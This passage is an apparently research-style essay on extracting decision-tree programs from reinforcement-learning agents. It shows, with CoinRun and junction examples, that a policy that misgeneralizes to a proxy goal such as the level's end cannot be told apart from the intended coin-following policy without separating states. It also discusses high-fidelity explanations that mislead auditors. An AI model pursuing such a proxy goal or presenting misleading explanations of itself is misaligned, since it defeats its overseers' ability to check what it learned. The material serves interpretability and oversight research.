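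Hermann and colleagues call this ease of extraction "availability", and they varied it by changing the sizes of a circle and a square in an image. When both shapes predicted the label equally well, the network relied more on the circle the larger it was relative to the square. The bias towards the more available feature grew with the number of layers and was largely absent in linear models. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a shortcut becomes more available the more closely it correlates with the true label. A wall takes up more of the picture than a coin, which fits what the CoinRun critic learned. The actor's policy of always going right is easier still, since the actor doesn't have to find the wall or the coin.

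For agents, dependence on a feature can be a matter of degree. Brown and Young scored how strongly each of their maze agents valued each colour and shape. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and valued diamonds only a little. The scores were consistent enough to predict the preferred object in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. An agent that learned to seek another red object before training on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

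### When the question has a single answer

"Coin or end?" has a single answer if, over the states that matter, changing one of these features sometimes changes the action and changing the other never does. In practice "never" has to mean "hardly ever", because almost any change to a picture can slightly shift the probabilities a network gives its actions. The coin policy and the end policy meet this standard. The always-right policy does not, because neither change affects it, so the answer is "neither". If a policy weighs the two features or switches between them, the answer has to give the weights or the switching rule. The answer also holds only for the network tested, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek obtained agents with different preferences from the same training procedure by changing only the random seed.

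## Why states in which the features coincide cannot settle the matter

An extracted program cannot reveal whether a policy follows the coin or the end of the level if the coin lay at the end in every state used to fit the program. The argument has three steps:

1. The extractor, meaning the whole procedure that fits the program, receives only pairs of a state and the action the policy takes there.
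2. Two policies that choose the same action in every state the extractor queries give it identical pairs.
3. If one of these policies follows the coin and the other follows the end, the extractor will treat them identically. Whatever makes it put one feature in the program and leave out the other therefore comes from the extractor and not from the policy.

Reading the program therefore should not change anyone's mind about which feature the agent follows. Suppose a designer thinks, before extraction, that the agent is 70 percent likely to follow the end. The chance of finding `end_x` in the program is the same whether the agent follows the end or the coin. By Bayes' rule, after reading the program, the designer should still believe the agent is 70 percent likely to follow the end.

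The program can still narrow down what the policy responds to. If it imitates the policy well by testing `coin_x`, the policy probably responds to the coin or to something that coincided with it in the recorded states. A careful reader would take `coin_x` to stand for that whole group of features.

### A junction with 100 states

Suppose the agent must turn left or right at a junction, and the policy always turns towards the exit. The extractor's table has 100 rows from training and two features, `coin_side` and `exit_side`. The coin and the exit are on the same side in every row, on the left in 50 and on the right in the other 50.

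Before any split, the Gini impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. Splitting on `exit_side` puts the 50 left turns in one group and the 50 right turns in the other, which reduces the impurity to 0. Splitting on `coin_side` produces the same two groups, so CART's impurity criterion does not favor either feature.

The software then has to break the tie. According to the documentation of *DecisionTreeClassifier*, the tree-fitting routine in the Python library scikit-learn, the routine shuffles the features before each split and chooses at random between equally good splits. With two tied features, about half of the random seeds should produce a tree that tests the coin. Fixing the seed produces the same tree every time, but that tree is no better evidence about the policy. A routine that kept the first of the best splits would favour whichever column came first in the table.

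In a larger tree, the tie can recur at several nodes, and the software breaks it separately at each one, so the tree might test `coin_side` in one branch and `exit_side` in another. It would then look as if the policy switches between the two features, although it only ever follows the exit.

A tree can also contain neither feature. In the corridor example, the coin policy, the end policy and the always-right policy all move right at every step of training. The table therefore contains only one action, and CART returns a single leaf with no tests. *ReShap* reports such trees for two Atari games in which the agents took the same action throughout the recorded play. The coin's absence from such a tree does not show that the policy ignores the coin, because a coin-following policy would have produced the same leaf.

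### Adding separating states

Now add 10 separating states, with the exit on the left and the coin on the right in five of them, and the reverse in the other five. The policy turns towards the exit each time, so splitting on `exit_side` still gives an impurity of 0. Splitting on `coin_side` now gives two groups that each contain 50 turns one way and 5 the other. The impurity of each group, and so the weighted average, is

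1 − (50/55)² − (5/55)² ≈ 0.165.

CART therefore chooses the exit. A single separating state would have been enough:

| Rows in the table | Impurity after splitting on the exit | Impurity after splitting on the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 coincident states | 0 | 0 |
| 100 coincident states and 1 separating state | 0 | 0.019 |
| 100 coincident states and 10 separating states | 0 | 0.165 |

CART picks the split with the lowest impurity, however small the margin, so a margin of 0.019 breaks the tie just as a margin of 0.165 does. Another million states in which the features coincide would not break it.

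This changes if the recorded actions are noisy. Suppose the policy turns the wrong way 10 percent of the time, at random. In the coincident states, wrong turns raise the impurity of both features equally, to about 0.18 on average, so the features stay tied. In a separating state, a wrong turn is a turn towards the coin, so with only one such state the tree has a 10 percent chance of testing the coin. With several, the tree usually tests the feature that matches the majority of their recorded actions, so the chance of error falls to about 3 percent with three states and 1 percent with five. Recording the policy's most probable action, instead of one drawn at random, removes this kind of noise.

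A single row is also easy to lose. VIPER, which weights states by how much the choice of action matters, draws a new table from the records before each fit. If it draws 101 rows with replacement and all the weights are equal, it will miss the one separating state about 37 percent of the time, and the tie will return.

Errors in the features are more troublesome than errors in the actions. Suppose the policy follows the coin, all 100 states are coincident, and the software that locates objects puts the coin on the wrong side in one of them. Splitting on `coin_side` gives an impurity of about 0.020, while splitting on `exit_side` still gives 0. CART will choose the wrong feature, `exit_side`, with every random seed because the software measured it more accurately.

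Refitting the tree with several seeds can therefore expose an exact tie, but a stable result does not show that the tree has the right feature. *Approximation Trees* (2018) examines this kind of instability by fitting several trees to a single random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. The fitted trees can differ because each fit uses a different random sample of artificial inputs, and finding the best split reliably may take a very large sample. A larger sample helps when one feature is slightly better over the distribution that supplies the inputs, but not when the two features are equal throughout that distribution.

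### Masking and surrogate splits

CART can also hide a feature that is nearly as good as the one it chose. After the tree splits on the better feature, splitting on the other separates little more, so the other may never appear. DTREG's *Missing Data and Surrogate Splitters*, part of the manual for a commercial tree-fitting program, calls this masking and gives height and weight as an example. If weight is slightly better at many splits, height looks unimportant. But if the user removes weight and refits the tree, height may replace it in a nearly identical tree. In Pong, the opponent's paddle tends to track the ball, so the position of either could mask the other.

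In *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, Therneau and Atkinson (2019) fit a tree to data from 146 prostate cancer patients to predict whether the disease would progress after surgery. They use their software rpart, a free version of CART for the statistics language R. The first split uses the tumour's grade, which reduces the impurity by 10.36 on rpart's scale. The next-best split, on the Gleason grade, a different grading of the tumour, would have reduced it by 8.40. The Gleason grade does not appear in the finished tree.

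The Gleason score does appear in rpart's list of surrogate splits. A surrogate is a test on another feature that sorts the cases in nearly the same way as the chosen test, and rpart uses it to place patients for whom the chosen feature is missing. To find one, rpart repeats its search for the best split, but with each case's side of the chosen split as the outcome to predict. Here, the Gleason surrogate sends 126 of the 146 patients to the same side as the tumour grade does, an agreement of 0.863. Sending everyone to the larger side would match for 85 patients, so rpart also reports an adjusted agreement of (126 − 85)/(146 − 85) = 0.67.

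At the junction with 100 coincident states, `coin_side` would be a perfect surrogate for `exit_side`, with an adjusted agreement of 1. With the 10 separating states added, the two features would match in 100 of 110 states, and the adjusted agreement would be (100 − 55)/(110 − 55) = 0.82. An adjusted agreement of 1 shows that the table cannot distinguish the two features, but not which one the policy follows.

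A variable importance score cannot settle the matter either. The score in rpart credits a feature for both its own splits and its surrogate splits, so that two near-duplicates do not have to share the credit for one set of splits. This gives the Gleason grade 20 points out of 100 and the tumour grade 28. At the original junction, the coin and the exit would get 50 points each, although the policy uses only the exit. Observational Shapley values have the same problem.

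### Possible ways around the argument

VIPER does not strictly fit the first premise, because it receives the oracle's action values as well as its actions. But it uses those values only to weight whole rows of the table, which cannot distinguish between features that match in every row.

An extractor could also record each action's probability, which contains more information than the action alone. This doesn't help if the two features have equal values in every state, because any pattern in the probabilities that fits one feature fits the other equally well. It can help if the features differ slightly but still call for the same action. Suppose the coin lies anywhere from one to five squares before the end, and the policy's probability of moving right rises from 0.90 to 0.99 once the end is within ten squares. Moving right is always the most probable action, so the actions alone don't show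 which distance the policy responds to. A tree fitted to the probabilities would find a clean threshold in the distance to the end and a blurred one in the distance to the coin.

Inspecting a network's internals can reveal more than watching its behaviour, because policies that act alike can differ internally. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to imitate the same optimal policy, each from a different random seed. They used a model checker, a tool that works through every state a system can reach, to find networks that behaved identically in all of them. Some of these networks ranked the input features differently by saliency. Such differences can affect behaviour in new conditions. When the environment changed, a combination of these networks could do better than the individual ones, which would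 be impossible if they all still acted alike.

This supports the second premise and shows what an extractor misses by looking only at actions. But saliency is weak evidence about which feature a policy follows, as Atrey and colleagues found with Atari agents. A stronger test is to replace part of the network's internal activity, as Mini and colleagues did with the channels that tracked the cheese. This makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else while the rest of the maze stays the same, which in effect creates a separating state inside the network. But the experimenter has to know which parts of the network carry which feature. Also, if the replacement activity comes only from training levels, it may move the coin and the end of the level together, in which case the ambiguity remains.

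The states the student visits in DAgger can separate features that coincide only because of the oracle's habits, but they help much less when the level generator causes the coincidence. In CoinRun, the coin sits next to the end wall and touching the coin ends the level, so even a student that plays badly has almost no chance of reaching a state that distinguishes going to the coin from going to the wall.

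If networks tend to learn the simpler feature, an extractor that breaks the tie in a way that favors simple features might pick the right one more often than not. That choice could be reasonable, but it would rest on general knowledge about networks, and the designer could make it without extracting a program. It would also fail in cases like the one Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied, where agents from the same training procedure had different preferences. When such agents act alike on all the queried states, an extractor with a fixed bias returns the same feature for all of them, so it must be wrong about some.

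### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

Measuring fidelity does not reveal the mistake. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this for explanations of predictive models in general. They divide features into those a user wants the model to rely on, those the user wants it to avoid, and the rest. In their first theorem, x₁ is a wanted feature drawn from a normal distribution, and x₂ is an unwanted feature that always equals x₁. The model outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and the explanation applies the same rule to x₁. The model and the explanation agree on every input that can occur, so fidelity is 100 percent, yet they have no feature in common. The junction example has the same structure, with x₁ as the coin's side and x₂ as the exit's.

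Their second theorem covers features that coincide only approximately. It concerns the best explanation that uses the wanted features and avoids the unwanted ones, and it limits how often that explanation can disagree with the model. The limit is

L + 2ε_R + ε_A.

L is the error of the best explanation that may use any feature. ε_R is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that relies on acceptable features. ε_A is the extra error from also restricting the explanation of that substitute to acceptable features. The proof uses the fact that if two models disagree on an input, any third model must disagree with at least one of them there. If L and ε_R are each 1 percent and ε_A is 0.5 percent, the misleading explanation would be wrong in at most 3.5 percent of cases, so a user who demanded 95 percent fidelity would accept it.

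Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and showed them the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants. The students most wanted a model to avoid race and gender, and most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students most wanted it to use. They produced three explanations of this model, each with a fidelity between 97 and 99 percent.

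For the main test, they showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Race and gender included | Jail terms and failures to appear included | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 9.1% |
| First explanation | no | no | 70% |
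| Second explanation | yes | yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 88% |

Students who saw the third explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model itself. Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is large. It appeared even though the researchers had told every student that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

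The researchers designed these explanations to mislead, barring race and gender from two of them. At the junction, a random tie-break would produce the same kind of explanation about half the time without anyone intending it. Designers who hope their agent follows the coin would likely be pleased with a tree that tests `coin_side`.

The remaining six students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the argument, since the tool let students ask directly about the feature that worried them. The tool would be less useful for detecting a proxy that nobody suspects.

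### The same gap in training and in inferring rewards

The agent's own training has the same weakness as the extraction. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. A procedure that selects only for that performance returns an arbitrary one of these models. D'Amour and colleagues found that in computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, scored alike on ordinary tests but differently on tests designed to probe what they had learned.

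D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the best possible training score requires a misleading feature. For instance, one skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks could reflect information missing from the image, a model that ignored them might have scored worse in training. An agent that follows the coin in CoinRun scores no worse in training, so the task does not require it to learn the proxy. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe CoinRun as underspecified, and they conclude that the agent will misgeneralize whenever the learning algorithm's inductive biases do not match the designers' intentions.

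Extracting a program from such an agent adds a second underspecified procedure to the first. Training can produce a policy that follows either the coin or the end of the level, and extraction can then produce a program that tests for either one. All four combinations have a perfect training score and perfect fidelity, but in two of them the program tests for a different feature from the one the policy follows.

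Research on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour has found a similar limit. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works in its usual patients. They ask which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. They construct two models of the disease that agree on everything observable in the usual patients. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20 percent of the new patients and the second in 80 percent. Under the other, the first succeeds in 80 percent and the second in 40 percent. An observer who has only watched the system treat its usual patients cannot know which model it has learned, so cannot predict its choice.

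Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when past behaviour rules out some choice in a new situation. Roughly, it depends on how often the new condition occurred in training. As that frequency falls towards zero, their test stops ruling anything out. The coin never appears in the middle of the level in the original CoinRun, so the test cannot rule out any choice when it is moved there.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much an observer can gain by choosing the situations in which to watch an agent. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, and they distinguish two reasons this can fail. The first, representational unidentifiability, occurs when rewards differ only in how they are written. It is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each state never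 changes what the agent should do. The counterpart in a program would be writing `agent_x < end_x` instead of `end_x > agent_x`. The second, experimental unidentifiability, occurs when two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the observed environment. Langosco and colleagues place goal misgeneralization in this second category, since the situations that would distinguish the intended goal from the proxy arise only after training.

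In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or also a square y on the way. Watching it longer in the same grid would not show which is true, but moving the walls can. In one new layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows that it values y and roughly how much.

If the experimenter can rearrange the environment without restriction, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states, the procedure would take about 7 experiments to find the most valuable state, 7 to find the least valuable, and 7 more to place all the others on the scale between them to within 1 percent. In the paper's tests on mazes where the largest reward was 10, standard methods that observe only one environment had an error above 5 in the estimated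 rewards, even with the best choice of maze and settings.

The result assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment the experimenter builds, which a trained network may not do. If someone moves the coin and the agent gets stuck, its actions there may reflect confusion instead of a preference for the coin or the end.

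## Which features the program is able to mention

An extracted program can only test features in its vocabulary, the list of features and tests available to the extractor. The program can show whether a policy follows the coin or the end of the level only if the vocabulary contains both as separate items. If the feature that the policy follows has no item of its own, the extractor cannot put it in the program, even when the data includes states where the coin and the end of the level are in different places.

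In the junction example, with its 100 coincident and 10 separating states, CART correctly picks `exit_side`. Without that column, CART picks `coin_side`, the only feature left. The resulting tree matches the policy in 100 of the 110 states, a fidelity of 91 percent, and every random seed produces the same tree. A reader would conclude that the agent nearly always follows the coin, although the policy never uses it.

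A policy that acts on an unlisted feature therefore looks as if it acts on the listed feature, or combination of listed features, that best approximates it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as a common fault of explanations, which often depend on different variables from the model because variables correlate. Lakkaraju and Bastani expect it wherever the listed features are enough to reconstruct the unlisted one.

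The remedy is to list features even if nobody expects the model to use them. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) did this in *Distill-and-Compare*, where they fitted readable models to risk scores, including a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The readable model gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. A second model, fitted to actual outcomes, did give weight to the other eight. So the method correctly left out features that helped predict the outcome but that the score didn't use.

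### Lists of objects

For Atari games, INTERPRETER gets its object positions from OCAtari, a tool by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) that lists the objects in each frame with their category, position, size and colour. OCAtari can find objects by searching the picture for known colours or by reading the console's 128 bytes of memory, which is about 50 times faster. To decode the memory, the researchers compared the bytes with the objects on screen during play and changed single bytes to see what happened. On seven games, the memory method scored 94 percent on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious objects, while two neural detectors scored 77 and 31 percent.

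If nobody has decoded the memory, a learned detector has to supply the list of features. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) trained a detector without labels and used clustering to sort the objects it found into classes. It often missed the ball in Pong, and in Skiing it classified many trees as the player. A condition on the "player" in a Skiing program could therefore refer to a tree.

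These errors can carry through to the extracted rules. In Boxing, the best rules based on the detector's output scored 51.8, compared with 91.2 for rules based on true positions. In Pong, the scores were much closer, at 14.4 and 15.0. But a small loss of reward does not mean that the rules contain the right features. At the junction, a single misplaced coin made CART choose the exit even though the policy followed the coin. Small objects are hard to detect, so a detector for CoinRun might well locate the end wall more reliably than the coin and bias the tree towards the wall.

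### Relations between objects

Object positions alone are often not enough. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built SCoBots, agents that use fixed functions to compute relations such as distance and speed from the object list. A small neural network learns to act on these relations, and VIPER then extracts a tree from it. Without the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine Atari games, while the neural networks did clearly worse on only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions internally, but a tree cannot, which is also why INTERPRETER needs oblique tests.

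INTERPRETER's difference tests still cannot express every policy, because each subtracts one feature from one other. The corridor agent that moves right if 0.3c + 0.7e > x uses three positions. A tree would have to approximate its rule with several tests on `coin_x - agent_x` and `end_x - agent_x`, which might make the agent appear to switch between two goals. Relations can also merge the two features. For example, one SCoBots function gives the midpoint between two objects, and a test on the midpoint between the coin and the wall would not show which of them matters.

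A full list of features can be too large to use, however. The Seaquest list has 172 features, which make 14,706 pairwise differences, and Kohler and colleagues ran out of memory when they fitted trees to lists of this size. A longer list can also produce worse rules. With true positions and the same size of network, Grandien and colleagues' rules for Pong scored 4.8 with the full list and 15.0 with a shorter one. In Boxing, the full list did better, scoring 91.2 against 67.2 for the shorter one. Designers therefore have good reasons to shorten the list, but each cut may remove the proxy.

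### How a feature goes missing

OCAtari defines objects as small elements that the agent can interact with. This excludes scenery such as the maze walls in MsPacman, which the console's memory doesn't record as objects either. The end wall in CoinRun is also scenery, so a list made by the same rule would contain the coin but not the wall, and the program could mention the intended goal but not the proxy.

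In Seaquest, a submarine game, a bar on the screen shows the oxygen level. Kohler and colleagues note that an agent cannot learn to act on this bar if the object list omits it. If a network's input includes the bar and the network learns to surface when oxygen runs low, a program without the bar might link surfacing to something else that changes during a dive, such as the number of divers on board. OCAtari also has a setting that removes display elements such as the score and the number of lives, which would hide whether a policy changes tactics as the score rises.

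For their guided SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues removed by hand the features they considered unimportant for mastering each game. They removed the red, green and blue values of objects in all nine games. Without these values, a program could not describe the maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, many of which followed whatever was bright in the green channel. In four games, Delfosse and colleagues also kept only the two or four objects nearest the player. In CoinRun, the same rule could remove both the coin and the wall until the agent was close to them.

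The timing of pruning also matters. Removing a feature before training, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent's paddle in Pong, prevents the new agent from using it. If the feature is removed only before extraction, the agent may still use it, but the extracted program can't show that.

To save memory, INTERPRETER drops features that never change, such as the positions of the ladders in the game Kangaroo. This reduces the Seaquest list from 172 features to 54. Suppose every CoinRun level were 40 squares long, with the coin at the end. Then `coin_x` and `end_x` would never change, and INTERPRETER would drop both before computing differences between features. The test `end_x - agent_x > 0` would become `agent_x < 40`, which is equivalent in training but refers to a fixed place in the level and mentions neither the coin nor the wall.

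If the levels vary in length, the positions of the coin and the wall both stay in the feature list. The distance between them still never changes, so masking would remove it if the vocabulary listed it as a predefined relation, even though this distance changes when someone moves the coin. Turning off masking is not enough, because CART cannot split on a constant. The table needs levels with a displaced coin before the software checks for constant features.

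**Learned concepts.** A learned feature may contain more information than its name suggests. Concept bottleneck models first estimate a list of named concepts from an image and then base their output on those. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests several on images of robots, with foot shape deliberately left off the list. In one model, the vectors for the listed concepts still contained the foot shape, although the model made little use of it. Other models add a channel of unnamed variables to make up for an incomplete list. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) warn that information can leak through this channel, and that correcting a named concept often leaves the unnamed variables unchanged. Their model learns how the named concepts and unnamed variables are correlated, so correcting one also adjusts the other.

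A coin detector trained only on original CoinRun levels could fail in a similar way. Because the coin is always by the end wall in those levels, the detector might learn to report a coin wherever the wall appears. The feature `coin_x` would then hold the wall's position, and a program that tested it would appear to follow the coin even if it actually followed the wall. Running the detector on levels with a displaced coin would expose this error, and reading the coin's position from the game's memory would avoid it.

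A list of objects includes only what someone thought worth listing, so it may leave out a proxy nobody has thought of. A grid-based vocabulary requires less foresight because it records the contents of every cell. *SAFE Reinforcement Learning* (Nowé, 2025) shows a rule of this kind: the agent moves right if one cell contains a brick and another a red coin. Such a vocabulary would automatically include the end wall as a column of bricks. But the reader would have to recognise the column as the end of the level, since a brick in one cell could equally belong to a step or a platform.

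### What a CoinRun program would need

The three candidate policies differ in the objects and relations they require:

| Policy | Objects needed | Relation that sets the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | agent, coin | `coin_x - agent_x` |
| Go to the end wall | agent, end wall | `end_x - agent_x` |
| Go right | none | none |

All three also need the position, size and speed of nearby obstacles to time their jumps. Going to a coin on a platform requires `coin_y - agent_y` as well.

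Any feature list can express "go right", so the program may reduce to that rule when the list omits the wall. Suppose the list contains the coin but not the wall, the agent heads for the wall, and the table includes levels with a displaced coin. Ignoring obstacles, the tree then needs no tests because it always outputs "right", and the reader would correctly learn that the coin does not matter. Telling "go to the end wall" from "go right" would require both `end_x` in the list and states beyond the end in the table.

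If the agent follows the coin but the feature list contains the wall and not the coin, the tree can only use thresholds on the agent's position and distance to the wall to predict when the agent will turn back. These thresholds would partly fit the recorded levels, but they would fail when the coin moved again.

### Testing for a missing feature

If two states have the same values for every listed feature but the policy acts differently in them, that is a direct sign that the list is missing a feature. For example, when `exit_side` is left off the list, the policy at the junction sometimes turns left and sometimes turns right in states where the coin is on the left. If the policy has no memory and no randomness, this proves that it responds to something outside the list. Such a pair appears only if the table contains separating states, and it does not identify the missing feature.

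Tan and colleagues developed a statistical test for auditors who have only a fixed set of records and cannot query the model that produced the scores. They fit one model to the scores and another to the true outcomes, using the same features for both. If the score relies on a missing feature that also helps predict the outcome, both models should make larger errors on the same people. A positive correlation between the two models' errors therefore suggests that the data lack such a feature.

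They applied the test to four scores. The correlation was at or close to zero for three of them and between 0.10 and 0.13 for the fourth, COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. They studied COMPAS using records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county. A missing feature is a plausible explanation for the correlation. Errors can also correlate because both models are too simple in the same way, but random forests, which can fit far more complex patterns, imitated COMPAS no better. All the models missed the score by about 2 points on its ten-point scale, and adding 3,000 records barely helped.

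In the CoinRun problem, this test is better at detecting a missing intended feature than a missing proxy. To apply it to an agent, we could treat the action that the intended goal requires as the "outcome". If the agent follows the wall and the list contains only the coin, the model of the agent would make errors in states where the coin and the wall call for different actions. The model of the correct action would not, because the coin is enough to predict that action. The errors would not correlate, so the test would miss the proxy. The test would work in the opposite case, where the agent follows the coin and the list contains only the wall.

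More recent methods try to supply the missing features automatically, though mainly for image classifiers. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) starts from a user's list of concepts and searches a larger pool for additions that bring the readable model closer to the original. One pool contained 2,000 concepts, collected by asking a language model for the ten most important features of each class. For a bird called the yellow-breasted chat, the first additions included "tree" and "melodious song". The classifier receives only pictures, so "melodious song" must stand in for something visible. A similar search for CoinRun could also close the gap in fidelity by adding a feature that the agent does not use.

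## Choosing states that pull the two features apart

To find out whether the agent follows the coin or the end of the level, an extractor has to query the policy in separating states, where the two call for different actions. Anyone who can construct such a state can look up the policy's action there and add the pair to the table, even if the policy never reaches that state by itself. The choice of states also determines which behavior the program describes, because a fitted tree describes the policy over the distribution of states in its table.

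DAgger leaves the coin's position to the level generator. The student's mistakes can move the character but never the coin, so a program extracted with ordinary DAgger describes the policy only in the states that the oracle and the students reach in training levels.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) trains one network to act under many hypotheses about which inputs matter, then asks the expert for the right action in states where the hypotheses disagree. This needs far fewer expert answers than DAgger. But the states come from running a mixture of these policies in the environment, and in the original CoinRun, a policy that goes to the coin and one that goes to the end of the level would never disagree. Choosing queries by disagreement therefore helps only if some of the collected states already separate the two features.

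### Editing the level or the picture

The most direct way to get states that separate the two features is to move the coin, as Koch and colleagues did. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses a similar approach on two simple control tasks, where it sets a run's starting state to find out which inputs an imitator should ignore. A program extracted from CoinRun levels with a displaced coin describes the policy on those levels.

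Touching the coin ends the level, so in a flat corridor, an agent that always goes right stops at the displaced coin and never reaches the squares between the coin and the end. In the real game, it can jump over the coin or pass beneath it, but the agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues often picked up the coin, and those runs would supply few states with the coin behind the agent. The experimenter can avoid this problem by starting the character to the right of the coin or by letting it pass through the coin.

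Some displaced goals are also useless for the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a return on the true goal that is below the best possible by more than a set amount. A maze with the cheese moved out of its usual corner but walled off does not qualify, because no policy can get any return there. It would also be a poor query for an extractor, since even an agent that follows the cheese would have no path to it.

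Another option is to edit the image instead of the level. The extracted program then describes how the policy acts on training frames with one object altered. Shah and colleagues hid the coin, which tests whether the policy responds to its presence but gives a coin-following agent nowhere else to go. Pasting the coin elsewhere in the frame would give the agent another destination, but Atrey and colleagues point out that such edits risk producing images the game never draws.

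The tree takes `coin_x` as input, but the CoinRun policy takes pixels, so the experimenter has to render the edited object list as an image before the policy can respond to the change.

### Sampling the features separately

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe an algorithm, TREPAN, that can automatically generate inputs in which coincident features differ. TREPAN grows a decision tree from a trained network, generating new inputs at each node for the network to classify. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node. In their experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before each split, counting both recorded and generated ones.

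At the junction with 100 coincident states, TREPAN would add 900 generated states. The coin and the exit are each on the left in half of the states, so drawing their positions independently puts them on opposite sides in about 450 of the new ones. Splitting on the exit still gives a Gini impurity of 0, while splitting on the coin now gives about 0.495. TREPAN scores splits with a different measure, but it would also choose the exit.

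The resulting tree describes the policy in a world where each feature keeps its usual frequencies but varies independently of the others. Many of the resulting combinations of feature values would be impossible in CoinRun. If levels vary in length and TREPAN draws the positions of the coin and the end of the level separately, the coin lies beyond the end in about half of the draws where the two positions differ. The draws also stay within the range of values seen in training, apart from a little smoothing. If every level is 40 squares long, nearly every draw puts the coin at or close to square 40. If lengths run from 20 to 60, the coin almost never lands on square 10. The designer would have to widen the range by hand.

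Craven and Shavlik report fidelities between 86 and 96 percent on four datasets. They measured these on held-out examples from the original data, where the features were as correlated as in the training data, so the figures don't show how well the trees match the networks on the generated inputs.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, keep the generated inputs closer to the data. They fit a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points) to the training inputs and draw new inputs from it, again subject to the tests on the path. Features vary independently within a cloud, but the centres of the clouds follow the correlations in the data. Suppose the lengths of CoinRun levels are spread evenly between 20 and 60 squares. With a single cloud, the coin and the end of the level would typically be about 16 squares apart. With ten clouds that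 each cover four squares, the gap would typically be less than two squares, and few draws would put the agent inside it. The tree describes the policy on inputs scattered around the training data, so its usefulness here depends on how widely they are scattered.

They also prove that, with enough samples, their tree converges to the one the same greedy procedure would grow from unlimited data. The proof assumes that no node has two equally good splits, and they consider such ties very unlikely in practice. But coincident features do tie wherever the sampling distribution keeps them together.

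### Searching for counterexamples

An extractor can search for inputs on which its program is wrong, instead of relying on sampled inputs to reveal errors. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for networks that read a string one character at a time and accept or reject it. The extracted program is a finite automaton, a set of states with a rule for moving between them at each character.

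The L* algorithm builds the automaton from the network's outputs on strings that L* selects. To check the automaton, the method compares it with a second, rougher model that groups similar internal states of the network. When the comparison reveals a conflict, the method runs the network on the strings concerned. If the automaton is wrong about a string, L* uses that string as a counterexample to revise the automaton. Otherwise, the method divides the groups more finely and continues.

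One of the networks was trained to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The search found within seconds that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied at the start.

This kind of search suits the coin problem well because nobody has to name the proxy to look for separating states. If the extracted program tests the coin's position but the agent heads for the end of the level, the states where program and agent disagree are separating states. However, someone has to decide which CoinRun levels the search may construct, whereas a language network can take any string as input. If the search can rearrange obstacles but never move the coin, it will not find the error.

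Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the automaton matches the network. Weiss and colleagues note that the two may differ even when both of the models they compare agree. The method also works poorly for summarising a network that has learned something complicated. For the email network, the last automaton extracted before time ran out had 134 states and did little better than chance at predicting the network's answers on the training strings.

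A program refined in this way describes the policy on the recorded states and the exceptions found so far. Because the search deliberately looks for errors, the number of counterexamples in the table does not measure how often such states would occur in use.

### Searching for levels with high regret

Another approach is to search for levels where the agent has high regret by the designers' standard. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. Suppose the coin is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.999, and the fastest route to a displaced coin takes 30 steps. The best return is 10 × 0.999²⁹, or about 9.7. An agent that runs past the coin and never goes back gets 0, so its regret is about 9.7. In an original level, running to the end also collects the coin, so the agent's regret is close to 0.

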